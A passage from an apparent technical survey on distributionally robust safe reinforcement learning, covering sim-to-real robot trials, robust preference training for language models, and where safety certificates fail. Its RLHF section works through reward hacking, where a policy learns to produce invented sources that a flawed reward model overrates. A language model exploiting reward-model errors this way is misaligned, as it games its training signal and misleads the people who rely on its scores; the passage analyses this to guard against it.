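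A simpler safeguard is to train with a smaller budget than the actual one. The researchers tried this on the car with training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell, but not enough to meet the actual budget, and with a budget of 0 the algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint. A smaller budget also requires the policy to be more cautious in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

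The policies learned without real data, but the researchers tuned the penalty weight on the robots. This can make the final result look slightly too good, so a designer who does the same should confirm the chosen policy in new trials.

### What five or ten trials can show

A few trials can give a reasonable estimate of a cost that occurs often. The Go1 can violate a joint limit at any step, so each trial provides many observations.

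A few successful trials cannot rule out rare failures. SPiDR's policies completed all their Go1 trials without falling, but after ten successful trials, the probability of a fall could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After five, it could be as high as 45%. Fifty successful trials, or ten for each of five trained policies, would lower the limit only to about 6%, while the example robot's budget allows a collision probability of 0.09%. Extra trials in one laboratory also provide little evidence about other places, which may differ more from the simulator.

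Small experiments can still reveal large differences between methods. With RAMU, the risk-averse method that alters recorded steps, at its default settings, the Go1 robot followed the commands in only 12% (plus or minus 4.8%) of trials and fell in the rest. This was hard to foresee from simulation, where RAMU and SPiDR had performed comparably on four standard control tasks.

RAMU trained in a single nominal simulator, while SPiDR trained across randomized ones, so the comparison doesn't show that RAMU's ambiguity set was at fault. The researchers believe this difference in training was the main reason for the falls, and suggest that RAMU might transfer better with domain randomization. They didn't test that combination because RAMU's official version doesn't include it.

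### A floor outside the simulator's range

Changing a simulator's parameters can't reproduce some shifts. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, using TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. They show that changing a simulator's friction, mass or damping has the same effect as adding torque at the joints. But the simulator's equations limit which torques these changes can produce. For example, if the equations treat the joints as rigid, no choice of mass or friction makes them springy.

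Cha and colleagues instead generate a small neural network with random weights at the start of each training episode. The weights stay fixed during the episode, while the network converts the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres at the joints and forces of up to 80 newtons on the body. Each episode therefore has its own consistent pattern of errors, which can be more complicated than a change in friction. Half of the training environments have no such disturbance, so that the policy can learn a normal gait.

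They compared this method with domain randomization and with an earlier technique that applies random forces. On an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, all three worked about equally well, though domain randomization followed turning commands most accurately. The robot then had to walk at 0.4 m/s on a gym mat 6 cm thick. The table compares the results on the mat with those from two simulated tests.

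| Training method | Simulated: parameters 10% beyond training ranges | Simulated: soft, bumpy ground and altered feet | Real: gym mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 89.5% of runs succeeded | All three policies fell within 6 seconds | Fell with every training seed |
| Random forces | 77.9% | One of three kept walking for 60 seconds | Mixed results |
| Random networks | 98.4% | All three kept walking | Succeeded with every seed |

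Domain randomization did better than random forces in the test with wider parameter ranges, but random forces did better on the mat. The test with soft ground ranked the methods correctly because it changed the physics that training had left out. A designer who only widens the existing parameter ranges could therefore pick the wrong policy.

An ambiguity set over the same parameters would not have covered the soft mat either. Domain randomization had varied friction, mass, damping and several other quantities, but none of them makes the ground soft, so worst-case training over those ranges would still have used a rigid floor. A Wasserstein set around the distribution of the robot's next position could in principle include a foot that sinks, if the set's radius were large enough.

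The evidence for the new method is limited. The mat was 2 m long, so crossing it at the target speed took about five seconds. The experiment had no cost budget, and a humanoid that stays upright may still strain its joints or bump into people.

### Measuring the new conditions

Engineers can also wait until they know the deployment conditions and adapt the policy to them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested this strategy on a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. Their method has four steps:

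1. Train a policy in simulation, along with a model that predicts the robot's motion.
2. Run 20 different policies on the real robot under the new conditions, for about 30 minutes in total.
3. Adjust the motion model to fit the new data.
4. Continue training the policy inside the adjusted model, without further real trials.

In one test, the robot carried a payload of 15 kg, about 80% of its own weight. In the other, it walked on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The original policy, trained with payloads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients of at least 0.4, failed all five trials in each test. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the oil.

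Differences this large are unlikely to be luck. If the two policies on the oiled sheet were equally reliable, the chance that all five successes would come from the adapted one would be 1 in 252. But the trials don't establish a low failure rate. With one failure in five trials under the payload, the true failure probability could be as high as 66% at 95% confidence.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with other strategies only in simulation:

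| Method | Success with 15 kg payload | Success on low-friction floor |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Domain randomization, wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Policy that infers conditions from recent motion | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator with payload and friction fitted to data | 96% | 0% |
| Adapted motion model | 97% | 99% |

The wide ranges included both test conditions, yet the robot learned to walk on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure. An oversized ambiguity set can cause this kind of conservatism. However, the robot remained stable, so it would have scored better on a test of safety alone.

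The fitted simulator failed on the slippery floor because its estimated friction coefficient was 0.89, while the true value was 0.25. An ambiguity set centred on that estimate would have needed a very large radius to include the true value.

The learned motion model can also give the optimizer wrong predictions. When Dai and colleagues trained it on data from a single policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell immediately. Training on more varied data reduced this problem, as did penalizing states where several versions of the model made different predictions. With a moderate penalty, the success rate on the simulated slippery floor rose from 77.6% to 93.6%, but a penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 60.4%.

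Adaptation has a serious safety drawback because the robot must operate under the new conditions before it has a policy that can handle them. If the original policy always fails under a heavy payload, collecting the data may cause the falls the designer wants to prevent. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as future work. Each new payload or floor may also need its own data, while a hedge is in place from the first day.

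Cha and colleagues train on randomly sampled disturbances, and Dai and colleagues train on one estimated environment with a penalty for uncertainty, so neither the humanoid experiment nor the payload experiment optimizes over an ambiguity set. Their results therefore don't support worst-case training, though they are evidence against relying on ordinary domain randomization.

### Recorded shifts in voting data

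Recorded data let researchers study real shifts without putting anyone at risk. Mu and colleagues compared separate and joint limits using voting data from an experiment that randomly assigned letters to people in several cities and recorded who then voted.

Mu and colleagues estimated the results of their trained policies without using them to send letters. They gave more weight to people who happened to receive the treatment that the policy would have chosen. This works because the assignment was random, but it discards a lot of data. Each of the four letters went to about 11% of people, so only about 1,300 of the 12,000 test records are relevant to a policy that sends everyone the same letter.

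The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the ambiguity set's shape, because all the policies had the same linear form and learned from the same records. Separate limits improved on ordinary training, but a joint Kullback-Leibler set did not. The joint set did help in a simulated test with continuous rewards, which supports the explanation that binary outcomes such as voting make it ineffective.

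Mu and colleagues deliberately chose cities with large differences in population, so the result is not an estimate of the typical benefit. They also expected most of the shift to be in the population, so they set the radius for rewards to 0.001. A designer who guessed wrong about the kind of shift might see no gain. Their other test on real data used labelled photographs and an artificial shift, in which one group made up 70% of the training examples and 15% of the test examples.

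### Large benchmarks of recorded shifts

The broadest evidence from recorded shifts is less favourable to robust methods. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 45 methods, including ordinary and distributionally robust ones, on eight tabular datasets with 172 pairs of training and test distributions, trying 90,000 configurations. Li and colleagues cite the 2026 journal version as an example of testing such methods in the environments where people would use them.

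Robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones. The type of prediction model and the training settings had a bigger effect than the ambiguity set or its radius. Wang and colleagues also found that the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed more often than the mix of inputs, although machine-learning research concentrates on the mix. For the example robot, a higher chance of collision on wet floors would be a change in the relationship, while more wet floors would be a change in the mix.

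*TableShift*, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, provides similar evidence and includes distributionally robust methods. According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), improving accuracy on the training distribution is likely to improve accuracy after a shift too. A robust method that lowers accuracy on the training distribution therefore has to make up for that loss before it helps. The paper still describes as promising the combination of better neural networks with training that protects the worst-performing group.

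These findings apply only partly to safe reinforcement learning. Unlike a prediction model's errors, a robot's actions determine what it encounters next. In yes-or-no prediction, reweighting individual examples can also leave the best decision unchanged, as the earlier work on robust classifiers showed. A designer can't infer from good average accuracy whether a policy would stay within a cost budget.

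Still, the benchmarks give designers reason not to add an ambiguity set to a weak model. They should first tune the ordinary method as carefully as the robust one and use its performance as the baseline.

Evidence from a dataset or a fitted model is also weaker than a trial in actual use. The cancer-treatment policy discussed earlier, for example, was tested on shifts in a tumour model based on 32 patients, not on patients. Li and colleagues say that shifts are well documented in medical imaging and in the perception systems of self-driving cars, but they leave extending their analysis to these areas for future work. The race-car trials tested driving only on a small scale, in an arena where motion-capture cameras tracked the car's position.

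### Isolating the ambiguity set

To find out whether an ambiguity set improves safety, an experiment has to change the set and keep everything else the same. The robot trials change other things instead:

| Comparison | What differs | Evidence about the ambiguity set |
|---|---|---|
| SPiDR and domain randomization | The penalty where simulators disagree | Indirect, since the penalty replaces a worst-case search |
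| SPiDR and RAMU | The penalty, the learning rule and the training simulators | Cannot separate the set from the rest |
| Random networks and domain randomization | The kind of random disturbance | None |
| Adapted and original policy | Thirty minutes of real data and further training | None |
| Separate and joint limits on voting data | Mainly the shape of the set | Direct, but for one-step decisions without a cost budget |
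| The benchmark by Wang and colleagues | The set, radius, model type and settings, each over many configurations | Direct, but for prediction only |

A cleaner robot experiment would train RAMU in randomized simulators at several levels of risk aversion, including none. With no risk aversion, the method takes a plain average over the altered next states, so the comparison would measure the effect of the worst-case weighting alone. Every version should have the same cost budget, training time and amount of tuning on the real robot.

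The test should include a surface or payload that none of the simulators can represent, and it would need many more trials than the existing studies. The researchers would need about 75 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 5%. They should also use several robots and floors, because 75 trials on one mat would show only how the policies handle that mat.

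## Applying the method to language models

AI companies also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models. The main shifts in this setting are in what people ask and which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The company trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

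Most robust versions of RLHF treat a whole response as one action, so the prompt is the context of a one-step decision and there are no uncertain transitions. As Zhu and colleagues put it, the designer hedges against shifted preference data instead of shifted transition laws.

### The nominal distribution

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the distribution behind a preference dataset as

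$$P^0(x, y_1, y_2, b) = \mu(x)\, \pi^0(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi^0(y_2 \mid x)\, P(b \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here μ is the distribution of prompts *x*, π⁰ is the model that wrote the responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, and the label *b* records which one a person preferred. The reward model learned from these labels is the nominal reward for the next stage of training. Safety training may add a cost model, which learns from labels for harmfulness. Each part can be wrong in deployment:

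- **Prompts:** A company trains an assistant on general questions, and a hospital then uses it mostly for questions about medicines.
- **Labels:** The people who compared responses liked long answers, but the users prefer short ones.
- **Reward or cost model:** The language model starts to invent sources, and the reward model overrates these responses because it saw few of them.

The last of these errors can appear even if users never change, because training itself changes the responses.

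### Reweighting preference data

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim to protect against a different distribution of prompts. They train the reward model *r* by solving

$$\min_r\ \max_{D:\, \mathrm{TV}(D, D^0) \le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_D\big[-\log \mathrm{sig}\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where *D*⁰ is the preference dataset, TV is total variation, *y*⁺ is the preferred response and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The function sig(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)) turns a difference in reward into a predicted probability of preference. Each training step works as follows:

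1. Draw a batch of comparisons and compute the loss for each one.
2. Find the weights with the highest total loss, among all weights within a distance ρ of equal weighting.
3. Update the reward model using the weighted batch.

In a batch of ten with a radius of 0.2, the two comparisons with the lowest losses get a weight of zero, and the one with the highest loss gets a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Similarly, when the language model itself is trained, it writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and weight moves to the prompts whose responses score lowest.

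As in the robot example, this kind of reweighting can't add cases missing from the data, and it gives extra weight to faulty records, which here are mislabelled comparisons. At a radius of 1, the worst comparison in each batch gets all the weight.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma 2B, a small open model, on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

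| Radius | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 80.9% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 71.2% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 48.2% |

The best average gain, 0.6 points, was about as large as the standard error over five runs. The gain on reasoning was larger, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

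Mandal and colleagues also tested a robust version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. At a radius of 0.4, accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of conversations from outside the training data, rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Accuracy on new examples from the training dataset also rose, from 60.9% to 62.2%, so part of the MT-Bench gain may be unrelated to shift.

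### Robust versions of direct preference optimization

For each comparison, DPO computes a margin, which measures how much more the trained model π favours the preferred response than a fixed reference model does:

$$M = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The loss is log(1 + *e*^(−*M*)), and β is a scale. Xu and colleagues built two robust versions. The first uses a Kullback-Leibler set, whose worst case weights each comparison in proportion to *e*^(loss/τ), as in the dual problem for such sets. The designer chooses τ directly, so the set's implied radius changes with the losses. The experiments used τ = 0.1, which gives a comparison 2.7 times the weight of another whose loss is 0.1 lower, and τ = 0.005, which gives it about 485 million times the weight.

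The second version uses a Wasserstein set and approximates the worst case with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. The theory behind this approximation sets the radius by the 1/√*n* rule, so it mainly covers sampling error.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then gradually changed the evaluation to favour anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, but both robust versions remained stable. In a larger experiment, they used preferences from a reward model called ArmoRM and tested on a public set of general benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Kullback-Leibler version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36.

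The instruction-following gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) started from the same Llama model, also used ArmoRM for the preferences, and reported 0.754 for ordinary DPO on the same benchmark. The training data differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but how a designer runs ordinary DPO can evidently matter as much as the ambiguity set.

### Separate limits for groups, prompts and labels

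Jian and Yang place separate limits on the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group and the labels. The limit on labels lets the worst case flip each one with probability up to ρ, which changes the loss to

$$\log(1+e^{-M}) + \rho \max(M, 0)$$

In ordinary DPO, increasing the margin always lowers the loss. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for any ρ below ½. At ρ = 0.05, that margin is about 2.94, which gives the recorded preference a probability of 95%. Training therefore no longer rewards near-certainty about recorded preferences that users might not share.

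The method searches for small harmful changes to the numerical representation of prompts. Jian and Yang tested it with a new mix of groups, synonyms in the prompts and a different reward function for the labels. With all three shifts at once, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method had an average accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 82.6% for ordinary DPO. Accuracy in the worst group was 79.9%, compared with 76.4%. Without any shift, accuracy was the same for both methods. The Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues also beat ordinary DPO under all the shifts on this model, but it did worse than ordinary DPO in nine of ten comparisons on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

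This method keeps the pairs of responses fixed, so it doesn't cover new kinds of response that the language model learns to write. Random flips are also a poor model of labels that are systematically wrong. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this limitation for robust DPO in general. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the error affects far more than 5% of the relevant labels.

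### An ambiguity set around the learned reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* places the ambiguity set around the reward model's scores. For each prompt, the errors over all possible responses can add up to at most δ. The standard worst case subtracts the whole δ from the most likely response, so the policy maximizes

$$\text{average learned reward} \;-\; \delta \times \text{probability of the most likely response}$$

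Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0.8, and δ is 0.5. The best robust policy then picks each response half the time, ignoring the reward model's ranking. The paper proposes minimizing worst-case regret instead, where regret is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy under the same changed rewards. In the example, the policy that minimizes worst-case regret picks the higher-scoring response 70% of the time.

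An experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used a separate reward model to measure improvement. The peak improvement was 0.79 for standard worst-case training, 1.20 for PPO, 1.27 for a variant of PPO called GRPO and 1.43 for the regret method. Standard worst-case training therefore did worse than PPO and GRPO, which are not robust methods. Even the regret method did not remove the error, since the training reward had risen by 2.53 when improvement on the separate model peaked at 1.43. A designer without a second evaluator also wouldn't know when to stop training to get these peak values.

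### What the Kullback-Leibler penalty protects against

Most RLHF already includes a Kullback-Leibler penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the one it started from. For each prompt, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where *r̂* is the learned reward. The penalty limits how far the policy can move, whereas the Kullback-Leibler set in robust DPO limits how far the data can move.

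The penalty does provide a form of robustness. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that a policy trained with such a penalty is also optimal for a worst-case reward, which an imagined opponent picks while paying a price for departing from the given one. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes the opponent can make. If Δ(*x*, *y*) is the amount subtracted from the reward of a response, the set contains every change with

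$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\Delta(x,y)/\beta} \le 1$$

For every change in this set, the policy's true expected reward is at least its penalized score. The reason is an inequality that holds for any Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] \ \le\ \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]$$

Within the set, the last term is at most zero, so the penalty covers the whole loss.

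But the set leaves out a common kind of error, where a reward model overrates one kind of response and is right about the rest. This error is outside the set because the opponent can lower the reward of some responses only by raising the reward of others. The guarantee fails only slightly if the error is small, but it can fail badly if the error is large and the response is rare in the reference model.

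Suppose the reference model invents a source in one of every 1,000 responses. The reward model gives these responses a reward of 5 and all others 0, while the true reward is 0 for every response. The best penalized policy multiplies each response's reference probability by *e*^(*r̂*/β) and rescales. With β = 0.5, the factor for responses with invented sources is about 22,000, so they make up 96% of the policy's responses. The policy's penalized score is 1.57, although its true reward is 0.

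Raising β to 2 reduces the share of invented sources to 1.2%. But it would suppress a real improvement just as much if the reference model rarely produced that improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a strong penalty limits performance unless the reference policy is already good, and a weak one lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

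A stronger penalty can reduce accuracy. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), where some accepted answers were wrong, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% by pulling the model back towards the original mix of accepted answers. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites another failure, which occurs when the reward errors have heavy tails. The average of *e*^(Δ/β) can then be infinite, in which case the inequality provides no guarantee.

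Developers can also make the reward model harder to exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on adversarial examples. Language models trained with these reward models stayed closer to the reference model, and a language model judge preferred their responses.

### A worst case on safety cost

In 2024, Josef Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which gives language models a cost budget like the robot's. The expected cost of the responses, as scored by the cost model, has to stay below a limit *d*. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a limit on the cost of every possible response would be hard to enforce with neural networks, so most methods limit the average cost.

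Little published work appears to make this limit robust to a change in prompts, which would require

$$\max_{\mu' \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu',\, y \sim \pi}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where 𝒰 is an ambiguity set around the training prompts. Suppose 1% of training prompts ask about drug doses, and responses to them have an average cost of 20, compared with 0.1 for other prompts. The expected cost is 0.30, within a budget of 0.5. If the share of dose questions rises to 5%, the expected cost is 1.10. The budget holds only up to a share of 2%. Reweighting prompts by cost instead of reward could enforce the robust limit, but it would not correct errors in the cost model.

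The nearest alternatives replace the average with a stricter requirement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high probability despite limited data. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs, requiring that at every cost level the share of responses above it be no higher than for a reference policy.

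This catches rare disasters that an average can miss. Suppose every reference response has a cost of 1, while a new policy has a cost of 900 once in 1,000 responses and zero otherwise. The new policy has a lower average cost, 0.9, but fails the comparison. Neither method places an ambiguity set around the prompts, so a policy that passes on the training prompts could still fail when users ask different questions.

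The experiments with robust preference training don't settle whether it would keep safety costs within a budget after a shift. They measured preference accuracy, learned rewards and general benchmark scores. On RewardBench's safety questions, the robust reward models of Mandal and colleagues did no better than the ordinary one at any radius. The experiments used language models with at most 8 billion parameters and did not test agents that act over many steps.

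A designer can check part of this without a new training method. They can group test prompts by topic, measure the average cost in each group and calculate how far the mix of topics could change before the expected cost exceeds the budget. People should grade some of the responses in each group, since the cost model may have missed some harms.

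## Finding what the ambiguity set leaves unprotected

A robust policy's certificate, its worst-case expected cost, protects it only under a condition. For a policy π, an ambiguity set 𝒰, a budget *d* and a true deployment model *P*\*,

$$P^* \in \mathcal{U} \ \Longrightarrow\ C_{P^*}(\pi) \ \le\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} C_P(\pi) \ \le\ d$$

If the true model is outside the ambiguity set, the robust guarantee does not bound the policy's cost under that model. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires the policy to remain feasible under the worst model in a "prescribed uncertainty set". The designer chooses that set, and the optimization does not check whether it contains the real environment.

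A policy can also be safe in an environment outside the set. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that a ball can have little or no chance of containing the true distribution and still give the statistical guarantee the designer wanted. Good results in deployment therefore don't show that the set was large enough to contain the deployment environment.

Some hazards may not have a true distribution. Gao and Kleywegt mention events that may happen once or not at all, such as a flood at a particular customer's building. The probability in the model is then a judgment, and the certificate depends on that judgment.

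### A certified action that exceeds its budget

In the running example, a Kullback-Leibler set of radius 0.05 certifies an expected cost of at most 1.32, within the budget of 1.4. Suppose the robot then goes to a site where the collision probability is 0.001 and the probability of a safe outcome is 0.949 instead of 0.95. The true expected cost is

$$0.949 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1.5$$

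The calculation behind the certificate was correct, but the action exceeds the budget. Only 0.001 of probability has moved, so the total-variation distance from the training distribution is 0.001. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite because the collision had a nominal probability of zero.

A total-variation set of radius 0.001 would have covered this shift, but only if someone had listed the collision and given it the right cost:

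| Ambiguity set | Worst-case expected cost | Decision | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.05 | 1.32 | Allow | 1.5 |
| Total variation, radius 0.001, all three outcomes | 1.5 | Reject | 1.5 |
| Total variation, radius 0.001, collision not listed | 0.51 | Allow | 1.5 |
| Total variation, radius 0.001, collision listed at a cost of 500 | 1.0 | Allow | 1.5 |

In the last row, the set contains the true probabilities, and the certificate still fails because the cost is wrong.

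### Where the gaps are

The easiest gaps to look for are events that the nominal model gives zero probability. The designer can list these events, add each one with a small probability, and recompute the worst case. Adding the robot's collision this way put the action far over budget.

A hazard missing from the state description is harder to find, because the model has no variable for it. In March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her movement history at each change. It recognized the emergency only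 1.2 seconds before impact.

The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A larger ambiguity set over the same states could have varied how vehicles and bicycles move, but the state still wouldn't have recorded that a person was crossing.

Protecting against a wrong cost function requires a separate ambiguity set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) adds a second ambiguity set for rewards, with its own radius, and the same construction would work for costs. The designer still has to judge how wrong the costs could be. In the running example, with a contact rate of 5% and no collisions, the action stays within budget as long as the average cost of a contact is at most 28. An engineer can compare that figure with injury and repair records.

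An ambiguity set that covers each shift alone can fail to cover a combination of them. If two shifts each move the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.004, together they can move it by up to 0.008. A radius based on the largest single shift would then be too small.

Real combinations can also include errors by the system itself. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran her over and stopped. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next. The car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, and the software mistook the crash for a side impact. Partly because of a map error, the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping, dragging her 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

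Company staff called tracking the pedestrian through this sequence an "insane hypothetical". Cruise added a safeguard for this combination of events only after someone had been injured. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the company then recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that would keep them stationary in similar cases.

The environment can also change in response to the policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of autonomous vehicles that affect how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The transition probabilities then depend on the policy, so data collected under an old policy can be misleading about a new one.

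Suppose people learn that the robot always yields and start walking closer to it, raising the contact rate from 5% to 15%. The expected cost is then 1.5, even without collisions. The Kullback-Leibler set of radius 0.05 includes contact rates only up to about 13.2%, so its certificate doesn't apply.

One response is to rebuild the ambiguity set from data collected after each release and retrain. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, prove that for prediction models this process converges to a stable model, which minimizes the worst-case loss over distributions near the data it generates. They assume that the data distribution changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the model, and that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true of neural networks. A stable model can also be worse than the best one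 available.

Chen and Huang search for the best policy directly by comparing slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. On a real robot, that would mean deploying each policy. Neither method enforces a safety budget, and people could be hurt while the designer is still learning how they respond.

Each gap can leave signs that a designer or reviewer can look for:

| Gap | Before deployment | After deployment |
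|---|---|---|
| Event with no nominal probability | Accident records for similar machines include an outcome that the model treats as impossible | The event happens, or near misses become more common |
| Hazard missing from the state | Two situations that need different actions look the same to the policy | Classifications keep changing, or predictions keep failing in the same place |
| Wrong cost function | People who watch low-cost episodes find harm in them | Complaints, injuries or repairs have no matching entry in the cost log |
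| Combination of shifts | The policy passes tests of single factors but fails when they change together | Several measurements approach their limits in the same episode |
| Environment that responds to the policy | People nearby can observe the policy and gain by adapting to it | Behaviour changes at sites with the new policy but not at those with the old one |

Monitoring finds frequent problems much sooner than rare ones. Suppose an alarm goes off if the robot has 11 or more contacts in 100 episodes. At a contact rate of 5%, the alarm goes off by chance about 1% of the time, and at 15% it goes off about 90% of the time. But if the collision probability is 0.001, there is only a 10% chance of seeing a collision in 100 episodes. A single collision proves that the environment is outside the Kullback-Leibler set, whatever its radius, but only after the harm has happened.

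### Enlarging the set

A larger set can close these gaps when the missing distribution differs from the nominal one only in its probabilities. However, a larger radius doesn't add outcomes or state variables that nobody has listed, and it can make the certificate useless. If the set contains every distribution over the three outcomes, the worst-case cost is 1,000 for any action whose listed outcomes include a collision, so the certificate is valid but can't help the designer choose between those actions.

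*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in image classification, using methods that return a set of labels designed to include the correct one with a chosen probability. In tests on corrupted images, the number of labels grew steeply as one of the ambiguity set's two parameters increased. It approached the full list of classes, which always includes the correct label but doesn't help the user identify it.

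Enlarging a set can also add the wrong distributions first. In Gao and Kleywegt's greyscale example, a growing Kullback-Leibler ball includes the dark image before the true one. A designer who chose a ball large enough for the dark image but too small for the true one would add caution without getting the protection they wanted.

### Limiting rare events separately

Another approach is to give rare events their own probability limits. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (Caunhye and Alem, 2021) does this for emergency shelters in a part of Brazil prone to floods and landslides. The planner decides which past disasters count as rare. The method then limits the total probability of these rare disasters with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, and uses an f-divergence for the ordinary ones.

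Caunhye and Alem tested the resulting plans on 18 years of disaster data and classified two of those years as rare. The average unmet need, weighted by poverty, was 6,122 for their best method and 6,158 for a similar method without rare-event limits. The 0.6% improvement came from less caution about the rare disasters. The plan put less shelter capacity in Nova Friburgo, which a 2011 catastrophe had hit hardest, and more in a town that ordinary disasters affected more often. The experiment doesn't show that the method protects against a kind of disaster the planner has not listed.

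The Poisson limits would not suit the robot. With a single rare event, the 95% limits allow probabilities between about 2% and 37%, so even the lowest collision probability in that range would add more than 20 to the expected cost. The robot's designer would need a limit based on other evidence, such as braking trials or accident records from similar machines.

If that evidence supports a limit of 0.0005, collisions can use at most 0.5 of the budget, and the remaining 0.9 allows a contact rate of up to 9%. The training data alone can't justify this limit, since supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 collision-free episodes from conditions like the customer's. At a site with a collision probability of 0.001, the limit would be wrong and the certificate would fail again.

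### Using knowledge of the shift

Since training data alone can't prepare a policy for an arbitrary shift, Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, require some knowledge of the deployment distribution, such as the average age of future patients. This knowledge defines a set Π of possible distributions. Their method picks the member of Π closest to the training distribution *P*:

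$$P^f = \arg\min_{Q \in \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

It then applies the same adjustment to the observed data and builds an ambiguity set around the result to cover sampling error. The probability that the expected loss under *P*^*f* exceeds the computed worst case falls exponentially with the number of samples. Among methods with the same guarantee, this one gives the lowest upper limit on that loss as the data accumulate. But *P*^*f* matches the deployment distribution, and the guarantee therefore covers deployment, only if the designer's knowledge is correct and nothing else has changed.

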